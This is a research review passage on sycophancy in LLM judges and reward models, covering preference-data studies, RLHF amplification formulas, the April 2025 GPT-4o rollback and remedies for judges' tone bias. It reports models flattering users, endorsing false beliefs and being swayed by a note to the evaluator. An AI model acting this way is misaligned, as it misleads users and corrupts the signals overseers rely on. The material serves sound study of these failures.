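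The researchers tried this with best-of-N selection. A language model instructed to deceive wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and the reward model picked one. Even the ordinary reward model picked truthful answers more often than they appeared in the deceptive model's output. The version with the added exchange did somewhat better, so part of the preference for false answers was deference. An ideal judge, which always picks a truthful answer if there is one, did far better than either.

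On the hardest misconceptions, the ideal judge picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because the deceptive model had written no truthful ones. The ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, even though a truthful one was available for about three in four of these misconceptions. Picking from 4,096 answers is a much harsher test than choosing between two paragraphs. If only a handful are truthful, one of them has to outscore thousands of false answers, including the few that are exceptionally convincing.

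The result was milder when the reward model chose among more ordinary answers. A version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote 32 answers to each of three kinds of request. Users asked for comments on an argument they said they liked or disliked, suggested an answer to a factual question, or credited a poem to the wrong poet. The ordinary reward model consistently picked more sycophantic answers than the version asked for truth. But the more answers it had to choose from, the less often its pick repeated the user's mistake about the fact or the poet, so on those two kinds of request its picks were less sycophantic than the answers Claude 1.3 typically wrote.

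### Praise added to a neutral answer

The sycophantic paragraphs in these tests argue for a belief but don't compliment anyone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested a more familiar kind of flattery. They generated 100 questions in which the user reveals an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to agree excessively with the user, and then rewrote that version to remove the flattery. The judges compared the two rewrites, so the plain answer had been reworded at least as much as the flattering one.

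Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, chose it about as often as people did, or less often.

The gap between people and LLM judges may be smaller than it looks, because the human raters could call a tie, and the researchers counted a pair as a win for flattery only if the majority preferred the flattering answer. If 20 of the 100 pairs had ended without a majority for either answer, for example, people would have preferred the flattering answer in 50 and the plain one in only 30. On average, the reward models chose flattery about as often as people did, but they often disagreed with people about which flattering answers were better than the plain ones. They disagreed with the human majority on 40.6%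 of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The plain answers were deliberately colder than the flattering ones, and some were probably shorter too, although Bharadwaj and colleagues aimed for equal length. In their example about the benefits of exercise, the plain answer has 9 words and the flattering one has 24, many of them praising the question as insightful. The plain answers were also not necessarily critical. Someone who asks whether modern art is lazy may get a balanced reply that neither agrees nor disagrees. The test shows that LLM judges prefer flattery to neutrality, but an answer that tells the user he is wrong might score higher or lower than a neutral one.

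GPT-4o's preference for flattery is surprising after its results in CALM, where a cheerful tone made it abandon 27% of the better answers. The subject may explain the difference, since agreement is relevant to a question about an opinion, while cheerfulness is out of place in the answer to a math problem. CALM's answers also differ in clarity, whereas two answers about modern art with the same content give a judge little to compare besides the flattery.

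### Kind wording in advice

Many people ask chatbots for advice about their relationships and problems, and these questions have no answer key. For such cases, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the sociological concept of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in a conversation. It defines social sycophancy as protecting face too much. Its benchmark, ELEPHANT, uses GPT-4o to check an answer for behaviours that protect face.

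Cheng and colleagues applied four of these checks to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets of preferred and rejected answers, two-thirds of them from PRISM:

- *Emotional validation* reassures the user and offers sympathy without criticism.
- *Indirect language* hedges, and suggests instead of telling.
- *Indirect action* recommends ways of coping when the user could change the situation.
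- *Accepting the framing* means going along with the user's assumptions. One user wants to become more fearless after some bad falls and a near miss with a car while longboarding. An answer that accepts the framing gives tips for courage, while one that challenges it explains that fear protects people.

The preferred answers had significantly more emotional validation and indirect language, which the researchers describe as matters of expression, than the rejected ones. The researchers found no difference in indirect action or framing, which they describe as matters of substance. In terms of the bread-delivery example, the raters rewarded the warm row of the table over the blunt one but didn't clearly reward the flattering column. An adviser who says "I can see why you feel that way, but I'd stop longboarding on that road" uses wording these raters liked and still rejects the premise.

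The evidence is indirect, because Cheng and colleagues compared average rates without controlling for anything else. The preferred answers may have been longer or more useful as well as kinder. A later version of the work, *ELEPHANT*, also concludes that preference data reward social sycophancy, but the differences it found between preferred and rejected answers are small.

It is also debatable whether validation should count as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a newer benchmark, criticizes ELEPHANT for treating warmth itself as a sign of sycophancy. To demonstrate the problem, *FIGS* produced deliberately cold replies that kept all of ELEPHANT's scores as low as possible. These replies passed both ELEPHANT and the FIGS sycophancy test, but most failed another FIGS test, which checks whether a reply gives the user a fitting amount of validation. If a grieving user's sadness is reasonable, a reply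 that acknowledges it is better, and a judge that prefers that reply isn't rewarding flattery.

### When the user is wrong

The same objection applies to agreement, since a model should agree with a user who says that the earth goes round the sun. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether the user's claim was valid before counting agreement as sycophancy.

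The preference pairs come from hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, limited to those in which the user makes some claim. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a language model from Google, labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and rated each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In checks on about 400 examples, the grading procedure agreed with human labels roughly 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

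| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
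| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider this preference too weak to support the common view that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They also point out that it is often strongest where agreement is right. Sharma and colleagues had drawn a more worrying conclusion from hh-rlhf, but the numbers hardly conflict. In their regression, a single feature can raise an answer's chances to about 56% with everything else equal, and one might expect a raw figure of 59% if people also prefer agreeable answers for other reasons.

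Even a weak preference can matter if it is spread across the whole dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes sycophancy as a diffuse signal that is hard to remove by filtering out some of the pairs.

Chatbot Arena is the exception. The gap there was larger when users made invalid claims about morals or other people than when they made valid factual claims. Arena's voters are ordinary users of a public website, while hh-rlhf used paid crowdworkers and Sharma's raters were bystanders. People may find it harder to reward a correction when the question matters to them. The Arena results fit this explanation, since the gap grew from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did. In hh-rlhf, it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

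But the figure of 23.4 is less certain than it looks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every category with more than 100 pairs, so this one may have only slightly more than 100, which would make the margin of error about 13 points in either direction. Arena's two answers also usually come from different chatbots, so the apparent preference for agreeableness, like the one for courtesy, may be a preference for a better chatbot's other strengths. In Community Alignment, where all the answers come from one model, the gap almost disappears. That could be because the comparison is cleaner, because the answers are too similar for raters to prefer one, or because the raters, who come from five countries, understood their task differently.

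The scale also mixes manner with content. A soft challenge gets 1 and a strong challenge gets 0, so a rater who prefers a gently worded correction to a harsh one appears to prefer agreement. A simpler measure avoids this by counting only answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In hh-rlhf and Arena, preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to fail in this way, and in Community Alignment there was almost no difference.

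A user's vote is a poor measure of what is good for the user. In a 2026 *Science* paper that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite, Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophantic AI makes people more dependent and less inclined to act considerately towards others.

### Judges with instructions to be supportive

An LLM judge can also prefer agreement because its instructions reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values, derived from real conversations with a chatbot, for those that would make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They selected 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value, using a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy.

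Some of the rubrics defined a pleasant value in a way that penalizes criticism. The supportiveness rubric rewards answers that "validate" the user's views and marks down those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewards answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A judge following that rubric would prefer the flattering answer about the bread boxes to the honest one, however kindly the honest one was worded.

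These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often, because the researchers deliberately looked for the most troublesome values. Twenty values picked at random showed no consistent effect. An answer can also be supportive without agreeing. A rubric could reward an answer for acknowledging the work that went into a plan and, under a separate criterion, for finding the flaw in it. The rubric that Claude Opus wrote merges support and agreement, so a judge has no way to reward a supportive answer that disagrees.

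Feedback on students' essays is a natural place to look for a criticism penalty because teachers have to point out mistakes. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), judges checked whether comments on essays were accurate and helpful, and accepted 88% of those written by people. The researchers read all 448 human comments that the judges rejected. Some deserved rejection, such as "same comment as earlier". Others were valid but terse corrections, such as "comma after to". The judges also rejected some warm, personal praise, including a remark that a student's contact with the library was "so cute".

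Those rejections don't seem to reflect a preference for flattery. The researchers note that the judges often penalised kinds of comment that language models seldom write, and both the terse correction and the affectionate aside fit that description. The judges also sometimes rejected teachers' valid comments that a claim contradicted something earlier in the essay, because the contradiction wasn't visible in the excerpt. Like Sharma's one-line answers, the terse corrections failed because they were right but didn't explain why. But the judges assessed each comment separately, so the results can't show whether honest feedback would lose to flattering feedback on the same essay.

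### Does kindly worded criticism still lose?

Honest and flattering answers can each be warm or blunt, which gives four kinds of answer and six possible pairs to compare. Existing tests approximate some of these comparisons and do not cover others at all.

| Pair | Nearest test | How it differs from the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and blunt against flattering and warm | Curt corrections (Sharma and colleagues); plain against flattering answers (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | The curt corrections give no reasons, and their rivals agree without being warm. The plain answers are neutral, not critical. |
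| Honest and blunt against flattering and blunt | Explained corrections (Sharma and colleagues) | Neither paragraph is especially blunt, and only the false one was selected for a high score. |
| Honest and warm against honest and blunt | Warm against cold answers (Ghate and colleagues) | The answers express opinions on social questions and don't criticise the user. |
| Honest and warm against flattering and warm | None | – |
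| Honest and warm against flattering and blunt | None | – |
| Flattering and warm against flattering and blunt | None | – |

The missing comparison, between a warm honest answer and a warm flattering one, matters most to a developer who wants a chatbot to be kind and honest. It would show whether courtesy is enough to protect criticism from a lower score, or whether the model judge penalizes criticism however tactfully it is worded.

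The indirect evidence is mildly encouraging for honest criticism. Explained corrections usually beat well-written falsehoods even without added kindness, and in personal advice, raters rewarded sympathetic wording without clearly rewarding agreement with the user's premises. Adding sympathy to an explained correction should therefore help it more than it hurts. However, Arena's votes on invalid moral claims and the strong preference for flattery among the LLM judges of 2025 are discouraging. Bharadwaj's pairs don't show whether those judges preferred the friendly wording or the agreement, because the flattering answers had both.

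A direct test would need little more than the bread-delivery example repeated with a few hundred plans, essays and programs. Experts would first decide whether each piece of work was good. Each piece would then get four answers of equal length and detail, and judges would compare the warm answers with each other and the blunt answers with each other. Half of the work should be sound, because if all of it were bad, a judge that always preferred criticism would get a perfect score. That judge would be as unhelpful to people with good work as one that always preferred flattery would be to people with bad work.

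## What happens to a model trained or selected by such a judge?

Training can turn a judge's slight preference into a large change in how a model answers. If a reward model scores blunt answers just 0.5 lower than others, a language model trained on those scores could almost stop writing them.

If r is the reward for an answer and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, perfect reinforcement learning from human feedback would produce

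new probability = old probability × exp(r / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty, so the model follows the reward more closely.

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are blunt, that they score exactly 0.5 lower than the rest, and that β is 0.25 (all three figures are invented). The weight of each blunt answer relative to the others is then multiplied by exp(−0.5 / 0.25) = exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. The blunt answers' total weight falls from 0.30 to 0.041 while the others keep their 0.70, so the blunt share becomes 0.041 / 0.741, or about 5.5%. The share would be about 21% with a β of 1 and 0.3% with a β of 0.1. The same judge can therefore have a mild or a drastic effect depending on β, which developers choose for other reasons.

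Best-of-N selection can have a similar effect. If 30% of candidates are blunt and a judge always scores them below the others, best-of-4 returns a blunt answer only when all four candidates are blunt, or 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8% of the time. This is an extreme case, because real scores also depend on other qualities. If those qualities give scores a standard deviation of 1, and blunt answers score 0.5 lower on average, about 20% of the selected answers would still be blunt.

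### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to work out when training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that

new share of agreeing answers − old share = Cov(A, exp(r / β)) / Z.

(Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers to a prompt, and it is positive if agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r / β) than the others. Since A is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side equals

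p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the old share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r / β) for agreeing and other answers. The formula works for any yes-or-no trait. For the blunt answers above, it gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.135 − 1) / 0.741 ≈ −0.245, which is the fall from 30% to 5.5%.

The starting model matters too, because of the factor p(1 − p). If that model almost always corrects users who think muscle turns into fat, p is close to zero and the reward model has hardly any agreeing answers to favour.

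When β is large and training changes the model only slightly, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections (the mean-gap condition). Stronger training, with a smaller β, can reverse the direction because exp(r / β) then gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of the corrections score 0 and 10% score 5. The corrections average only 0.5, so training with a β of 10 slightly favours agreement. With a β of 1, the few high-scoring corrections raise m₀ to 15.7, while m₁ is only 2.7, so training favours correction.

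Best-of-N selection works the same way, except that it uses the answers' ranks instead of their rewards. If U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given one, the change in average agreement (A) is N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)). When N is large, only the answers with scores near the top matter. This may be why best-of-N selection made some kinds of sycophancy more common and others less common in the tests by Sharma and colleagues.

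### From biased raters to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to how raters compare agreeing answers with corrections, the only comparisons that can create it. They measure the raters' bias as the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs, where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model learns them perfectly, this average equals the gap in mean reward. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair, agreeing answers score ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher on average.

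Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections but still have a lower mean reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, while the other 10% are so fawning that their chance is only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons. But if the difference in reward is the log-odds of winning, agreement's average advantage is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09. Win rates alone, like those in many preference studies, therefore aren't enough to predict which way training will push a model.

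Real preferences don't fit the formula exactly. In that case, Shapira and colleagues prove only that the gap is positive if the measured bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error.

They suggest that a rater might favour an agreeable answer because it seems more supportive or because the rater shares the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when users rate answers to their own questions, so they conjecture that this practice produces more sycophantic models. Chatbot Arena works this way, and its voters did favour agreement with invalid moral claims. A proper test would have the user and an outsider rate the same answers.

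### Reward gaps in three open reward models

To find out how common the gaps are, Shapira and colleagues scored answers with three public reward models, DeBERTa-v3, OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B. They took their prompts from Sharma and colleagues' questions. In some, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure, and in others, the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to put accuracy first.

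The agreeing answers had a higher mean reward than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest has over 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The corrections had the higher mean reward on most prompts, and the theory predicts that mild training on those prompts would make a model less sycophantic.

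Tone may account for some of the 30–40%. The two sets of instructions could produce answers that differ in warmth, confidence and length, and the researchers didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. A reward model that favours encouraging language could therefore show a gap even if agreement had no effect on its scores. Some prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. In another template, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreement deserves the higher score.

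Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gaps predict the effect of selection. They divided the prompts by the direction of the gap, had a language model write N answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best one. As N grew, the picks became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence for the theory because the researchers had measured the gaps on a different model's answers. They also found that a version of Llama 3 was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, but a single comparison can't show that a reward gap caused the change.

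### Subtracting points for agreement

The proposed correction lowers the reward of an answer that agrees with a false claim:

corrected reward = r − λ × A.

The smallest λ that keeps agreement from increasing is β × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. If every agreeing answer scored 0.5 more than every correction, λ would be 0.5. Among all models that agree with the false claim no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this λ is closest to the model that ordinary training would produce. In theory, using this λ therefore preserves as much as possible of what the model gained from training, but it doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model already had.

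A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ. Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement and identify false claims. Agreement is hard to detect when an answer endorses a claim only implicitly, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test the correction, but they cite a similar experiment in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activations, to recognise sycophantic answers, then subtracted the probe's score from the reward.

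In the test, the language model OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the reward model UltraRM picked one. The user liked the poem, disliked it or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged how often the feedback was more positive than the feedback to a user with no opinion. The researchers measured sycophancy as how much more often this happened when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. As UltraRM had more comments to choose from, this difference grew with the ordinary reward and shrank with the corrected one.

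The experiment shows that a penalty can reverse the effect of selection, at least for comments on poems. Papadatos and Freedman did not determine how much the penalty worsens the comments in other ways, so the result doesn't confirm that this harm is as small as possible. Their penalty also applies whether or not the user is wrong, so it could lower the score of deserved praise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

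OpenAI changed the rewards used to train GPT-4o, finished releasing the updated model on 25 April 2025, and began a full rollback on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. An agreeable model can therefore sound angry when the user is angry.

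The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first post about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

An invented example shows how changing the weights could turn a penalty for flattery into a reward. Suppose flattering answers score 0.5 lower on the main signal and 1.0 higher on users' ratings. If the main signal gets 80% of the weight and users' ratings get 20%, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.2. With a 60/40 split, it raises the score by 0.1. If 30% of the starting model's answers are flattering and β is 0.25, the first mix lowers that share to 16% and the second raises it to 39%.

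OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, a comparison with the existing version, also seemed to like it. But such tests partly rely on thumbs ratings, so they were unlikely to reveal a problem with those ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy specifically, and the company released the update because of the positive user data.

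OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings.

### Unearned praise in 2026

Newer models still praise people too much, especially on questions without a clear right answer. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) had four models respond to contributions from imaginary users, including answers to maths problems and opinions on moral questions. They found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies on moral reasoning, 53.9% of GPT-5.4's and 67.7% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Claude's rate was only 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry.

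The study counts praise as excessive if it goes beyond what the contribution deserves from that person. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves more praise than an engineer who does the same. For each type of praise, the calculation is

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise deserved).

A language model measures the praise in each sentence. The amount of praise deserved rises with the quality of the contribution and falls with the user's expected ability. Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted this part of the measure to their own judgements of 1,000 answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude.

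Those human judgements show the same contrast, though it is weaker for Claude. The researchers found excessive praise in 29.6% of Claude's answers on moral reasoning, 3.8% on economics and 5.7% on chemistry. Judging whether praise is excessive is also partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers who judged answers without special training agreed only moderately with the researchers (Cohen's kappa of 0.454, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

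The models mostly failed to adjust their praise to the merit of the contribution. Across ten groups of contributions sorted by how much praise they deserved, the average deserved praise ranged from 0.04 to 8.12, but GPT-5.4's actual praise ranged only from 0.43 to 1.87. Asking for an opinion by adding "What do you think?" raised GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2%.

Real conversations show a similar difference between subjects. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but the rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships.

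These rates are consistent with model judges having caused the praise, since developers can check a chemistry answer against a key but need someone's judgement to grade moral reasoning. But models could also have learned to praise from human writing or from the example answers used in earlier training. Testing whether judges caused it requires comparing models before and after a judge's grades influence them.

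### Tracing sycophancy to a training stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They used three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. A model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers gave each copy three sycophancy tests, for a total of nine combinations of model and test.

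Learning from preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine models, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. In the opinion test, OLMo 3's largest increase (11.7 points) came in a later stage that rewards answers a program can check.

In the ELEPHANT test, emotional validation and indirect language increased sharply during supervised fine-tuning, while accepting a user's assumptions was already common after pretraining. The models therefore became less blunt by imitating examples, before they learned from preferences. A judge may still have influenced them indirectly, because larger models already trained on preferences wrote many of the examples.

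*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3, using a different test. A user challenges the model's correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and the researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

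A judge's preference for agreement doesn't explain this rise. For about half of the training pairs, the developers used no judge and treated the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, while training on the pairs selected with GPT-4.1 as the judge produced less than half of the original increase. Reversing the labels on the pairs without a judge lowered the rate to 0.6%.

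The preferred answers in the full dataset were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. But Qwen3-32B gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and OLMo 3 apparently learned to do the same from subtle differences between the two models' answers. Tülu 3, whose developers used GPT-judged pairs throughout, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO.

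An increase in excessive praise after preference training therefore doesn't prove that the judge caused it. To test this, a developer could train two copies of the same model on the same pairs of answers. The original judge would label the pairs for one copy, and a judge corrected for any preference for praise would label them for the other. If only the first copy started to overpraise ordinary moral reasoning, the original judge would be the likely cause. The same experiment could test bluntness, using a second judge that gives blunt and gentle versions of an answer the same grade.

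## What makes a judge less sensitive to tone?

Scoring two answers separately can make a judge less sensitive to tone, but it doesn't remove the penalty for negative tone. Subramanian tested this with Kev-4B, a small typed decision model. When Kev-4B compared two answers directly, it kept only 7% to 40% of its verdicts after the better answer's tone became angry, fearful or sad, compared with 44% to 70% when it scored the answers one at a time.

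Other remedies change the judge's instructions, hide the tone from the judge or retrain the judge. Much of the evidence on these remedies concerns other biases, such as a preference for the first answer or for elaborate writing, so it shows only indirectly how they would affect sensitivity to tone.

### Telling the judge to ignore tone

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the judge's prompt saying that emotional tone and politeness shouldn't affect the verdict. CALM's prompt already includes instructions to ignore order, length and names. The added sentence would at least make clear what the developer wants graded.

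Judges don't always follow such instructions, though. Lukassen and colleagues found a position bias in all eight typed decision models, although every prompt told them to ignore order. Swapping the answers changed 8 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for the model Jev and 24 for Tev1. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the bias, because each answer appears once in each position. This doubles the number of judge calls, and it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. The same method doesn't work for tone, because swapping the answers doesn't change their tone.

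Telling a judge to ignore something can also have an unexpected effect. Subramanian told every judge to ignore claims about grading, then ended the wrong answers with a note to the evaluator. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the right answer 74.6% of the time without the note and 88.1% of the time with it, so it apparently counted the note against the wrong answers instead of ignoring it. Telling a judge to ignore tone might similarly make it look for emotion and react to it more. But instructions can also help. Sharma and colleagues got a reward model to pick truthful answers somewhat more often by adding a request for honest correction.

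Longer instructions seem to make judges stricter without changing what they react to. Gao and colleagues graded answers with a detailed rubric and with a bare request for a score from 1 to 10. The rubric lowered scores overall, but the gap between the altered answers and the plain ones was about the same under both prompts. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten language models check 600 answers to very hard questions against the official answers. Long instructions with examples hardly changed the judges' accuracy, but the share of their errors that came from accepting wrong answers fell from 81% to 52%.

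A researcher could test a tone instruction directly by sending CALM's rewrites to the same judge with and without that instruction in the prompt, and comparing how often the better answer wins.

### Being polite to the judge

The politeness of the request also mainly affects how strict a judge is. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, eight judges rated the relevance of passages to search queries from 0 to 3. The requests had five levels of politeness, from "Don't waste my time with explanations" to "I would be incredibly grateful".

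Let Δ be the judge's average score under a neutral request minus the human average, and let D be the change in the judge's average under a rude or polite request. Then

A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

is the change in the judge's distance from the human average. If A is negative, the request has brought the judge closer to the human raters' level of strictness, and its agreement with them should rise.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was the only judge with a clear pattern. Its scores averaged 0.54 points too high under a neutral request, and it became stricter when the request was very rude or very polite. In both cases, its agreement with human raters (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.43 to 0.48. A is the change in the size of a judge's average error, compared with the neutral request. If a rude request lowered DeepSeek's average score by 0.2, for example, A would be |0.54 − 0.2| − 0.54 = −0.2. Across seven judges, A and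 the change in agreement had a correlation of −0.68, as this explanation predicts. The judges' rankings of the passages changed much less than their scores. The largest average change in ranking quality was 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If a judge lowers every score by the same amount, the gap between a calm answer and its angry version stays the same. Being polite to the judge is therefore unlikely to reduce a tone penalty. Politeness could still matter to a developer who keeps only answers above a fixed score, because fewer answers reach that score when the judge is stricter.

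### Spotting the tone

Model judges are good at recognising tone. Given a prompt that Ye and colleagues wrote for spotting biases, GPT-4-Turbo recognised emotional tone in 96% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 72%. But when acting as judges, both models switched away from most of the better answers that sounded sad, angry or fearful.

Ignoring an angry tone is harder for a judge than recognising it, because the judge has to give the verdict it would have given a calm version of the answer, which it hasn't seen. A judge that notices the tone may even use it as a reason for its verdict, as Claude did with the dictionary question.

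Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results also suggest that the problem isn't how judges perceive tone. They had ten language models rate the sentiment of 501 sentences, using three prompts and four rating scales, and compared their ratings with those of ten people per sentence. On a scale from 1 to 7, a judge's average rating differed from the human average by only 0.07 points. For a single sentence, the typical error was 0.37 points. Whole answers may be harder to rate, since their tone can change from one sentence to the next.

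Detection is still useful for deciding which verdicts to check. A judge's own confidence is a poor guide, because tone reverses many confident verdicts. A separate tone rating takes one more request per answer, but it can flag pairs in which one answer is much angrier than the other for a person to read. Leaderboards can also use such ratings to adjust for tone statistically, as Arena does.

Passing the flagged pairs to another model judge would probably help less. All 15 judges in the 2026 rerun penalised emotional answers, and across the rerun's tests, largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of the LLM judges and the typed decision models (a correlation of 0.95). Gao and colleagues recommend combining several judges, which cancels errors that differ between them. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three models, the deviation from human sentiment ratings fell by 37%. But averaging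 doesn't remove a penalty for anger that all the judges share.

### Grading correctness and manner separately

If a judge gives separate grades for correctness and manner, the developer can decide how much each one counts. Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let M be a grade for manner from 1 to 5. With

total = 10 × C + M,

a rude but correct answer gets at least 11 points, and a polite but wrong one gets at most 5. Manner then decides only between answers that are equally correct.

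This works only if tone doesn't affect C. Asking a separate question for each criterion isn't enough, since tone remained a bias in all eight typed decision models when Lukassen and colleagues did this. Scoring one answer at a time may help because the judge can't compare an angry answer with a calmer one, but this explanation is a guess. Kev-4B is a weak grader in other ways. Its scores correlated at only 0.32 with human ratings of helpfulness, compared with about 0.50 for the best typed decision models.

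For questions with a definite answer, giving the judge a reference answer probably offers better protection. In Subramanian's version, GPT-5.6 writes one short reference per question, and the judge only checks whether an answer's conclusion agrees with it. Subramanian tested whether this stops elaborate writing from swaying the judge. When the worse answer was the more elaborate one, Jev lost 12.9 points of accuracy without a reference and 0.1 with one. Kev-4B lost 26.0 points when it compared answers directly, 12.2 when it scored them separately, and none with a reference. Tone should also matter less with a reference, because an insult doesn't change whether two conclusions agree.

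The method is also cheap when many answers share one reference. Choosing the best of 16 answers with Jev and a reference cost about half a cent per question, compared with about 8 cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and the two were about equally accurate. But the method gives no credit for a clearer explanation. Both answers in a CALM pair would match the reference and get the same mark. It also doesn't suit feedback on a business plan, which has no single correct conclusion to match.

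A checklist is an alternative for open questions. Subramanian's checklist has six general yes-or-no questions, on points such as completeness and following instructions. Claude Haiku writes three to six more for each prompt. None of the six general questions is about tone. Scoring answers with the checklist reduced Perplexity Decider's loss to elaborate writing from 23.3 to 9.6 points. On a test of instruction following, it raised the accuracy of four weaker models by 8 to 17 points, but it rarely helped the strongest ones. Writing the questions costs about 16 cents per 1,000 prompts.

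### Rewriting both answers in a neutral tone

A developer can also remove the tone before the judge reads the answers. A language model rewrites both answers in the same plain style, and the judge compares the rewrites. Rewriting only the emotional answer would be unfair, because any damage from the rewriting would affect only that answer.

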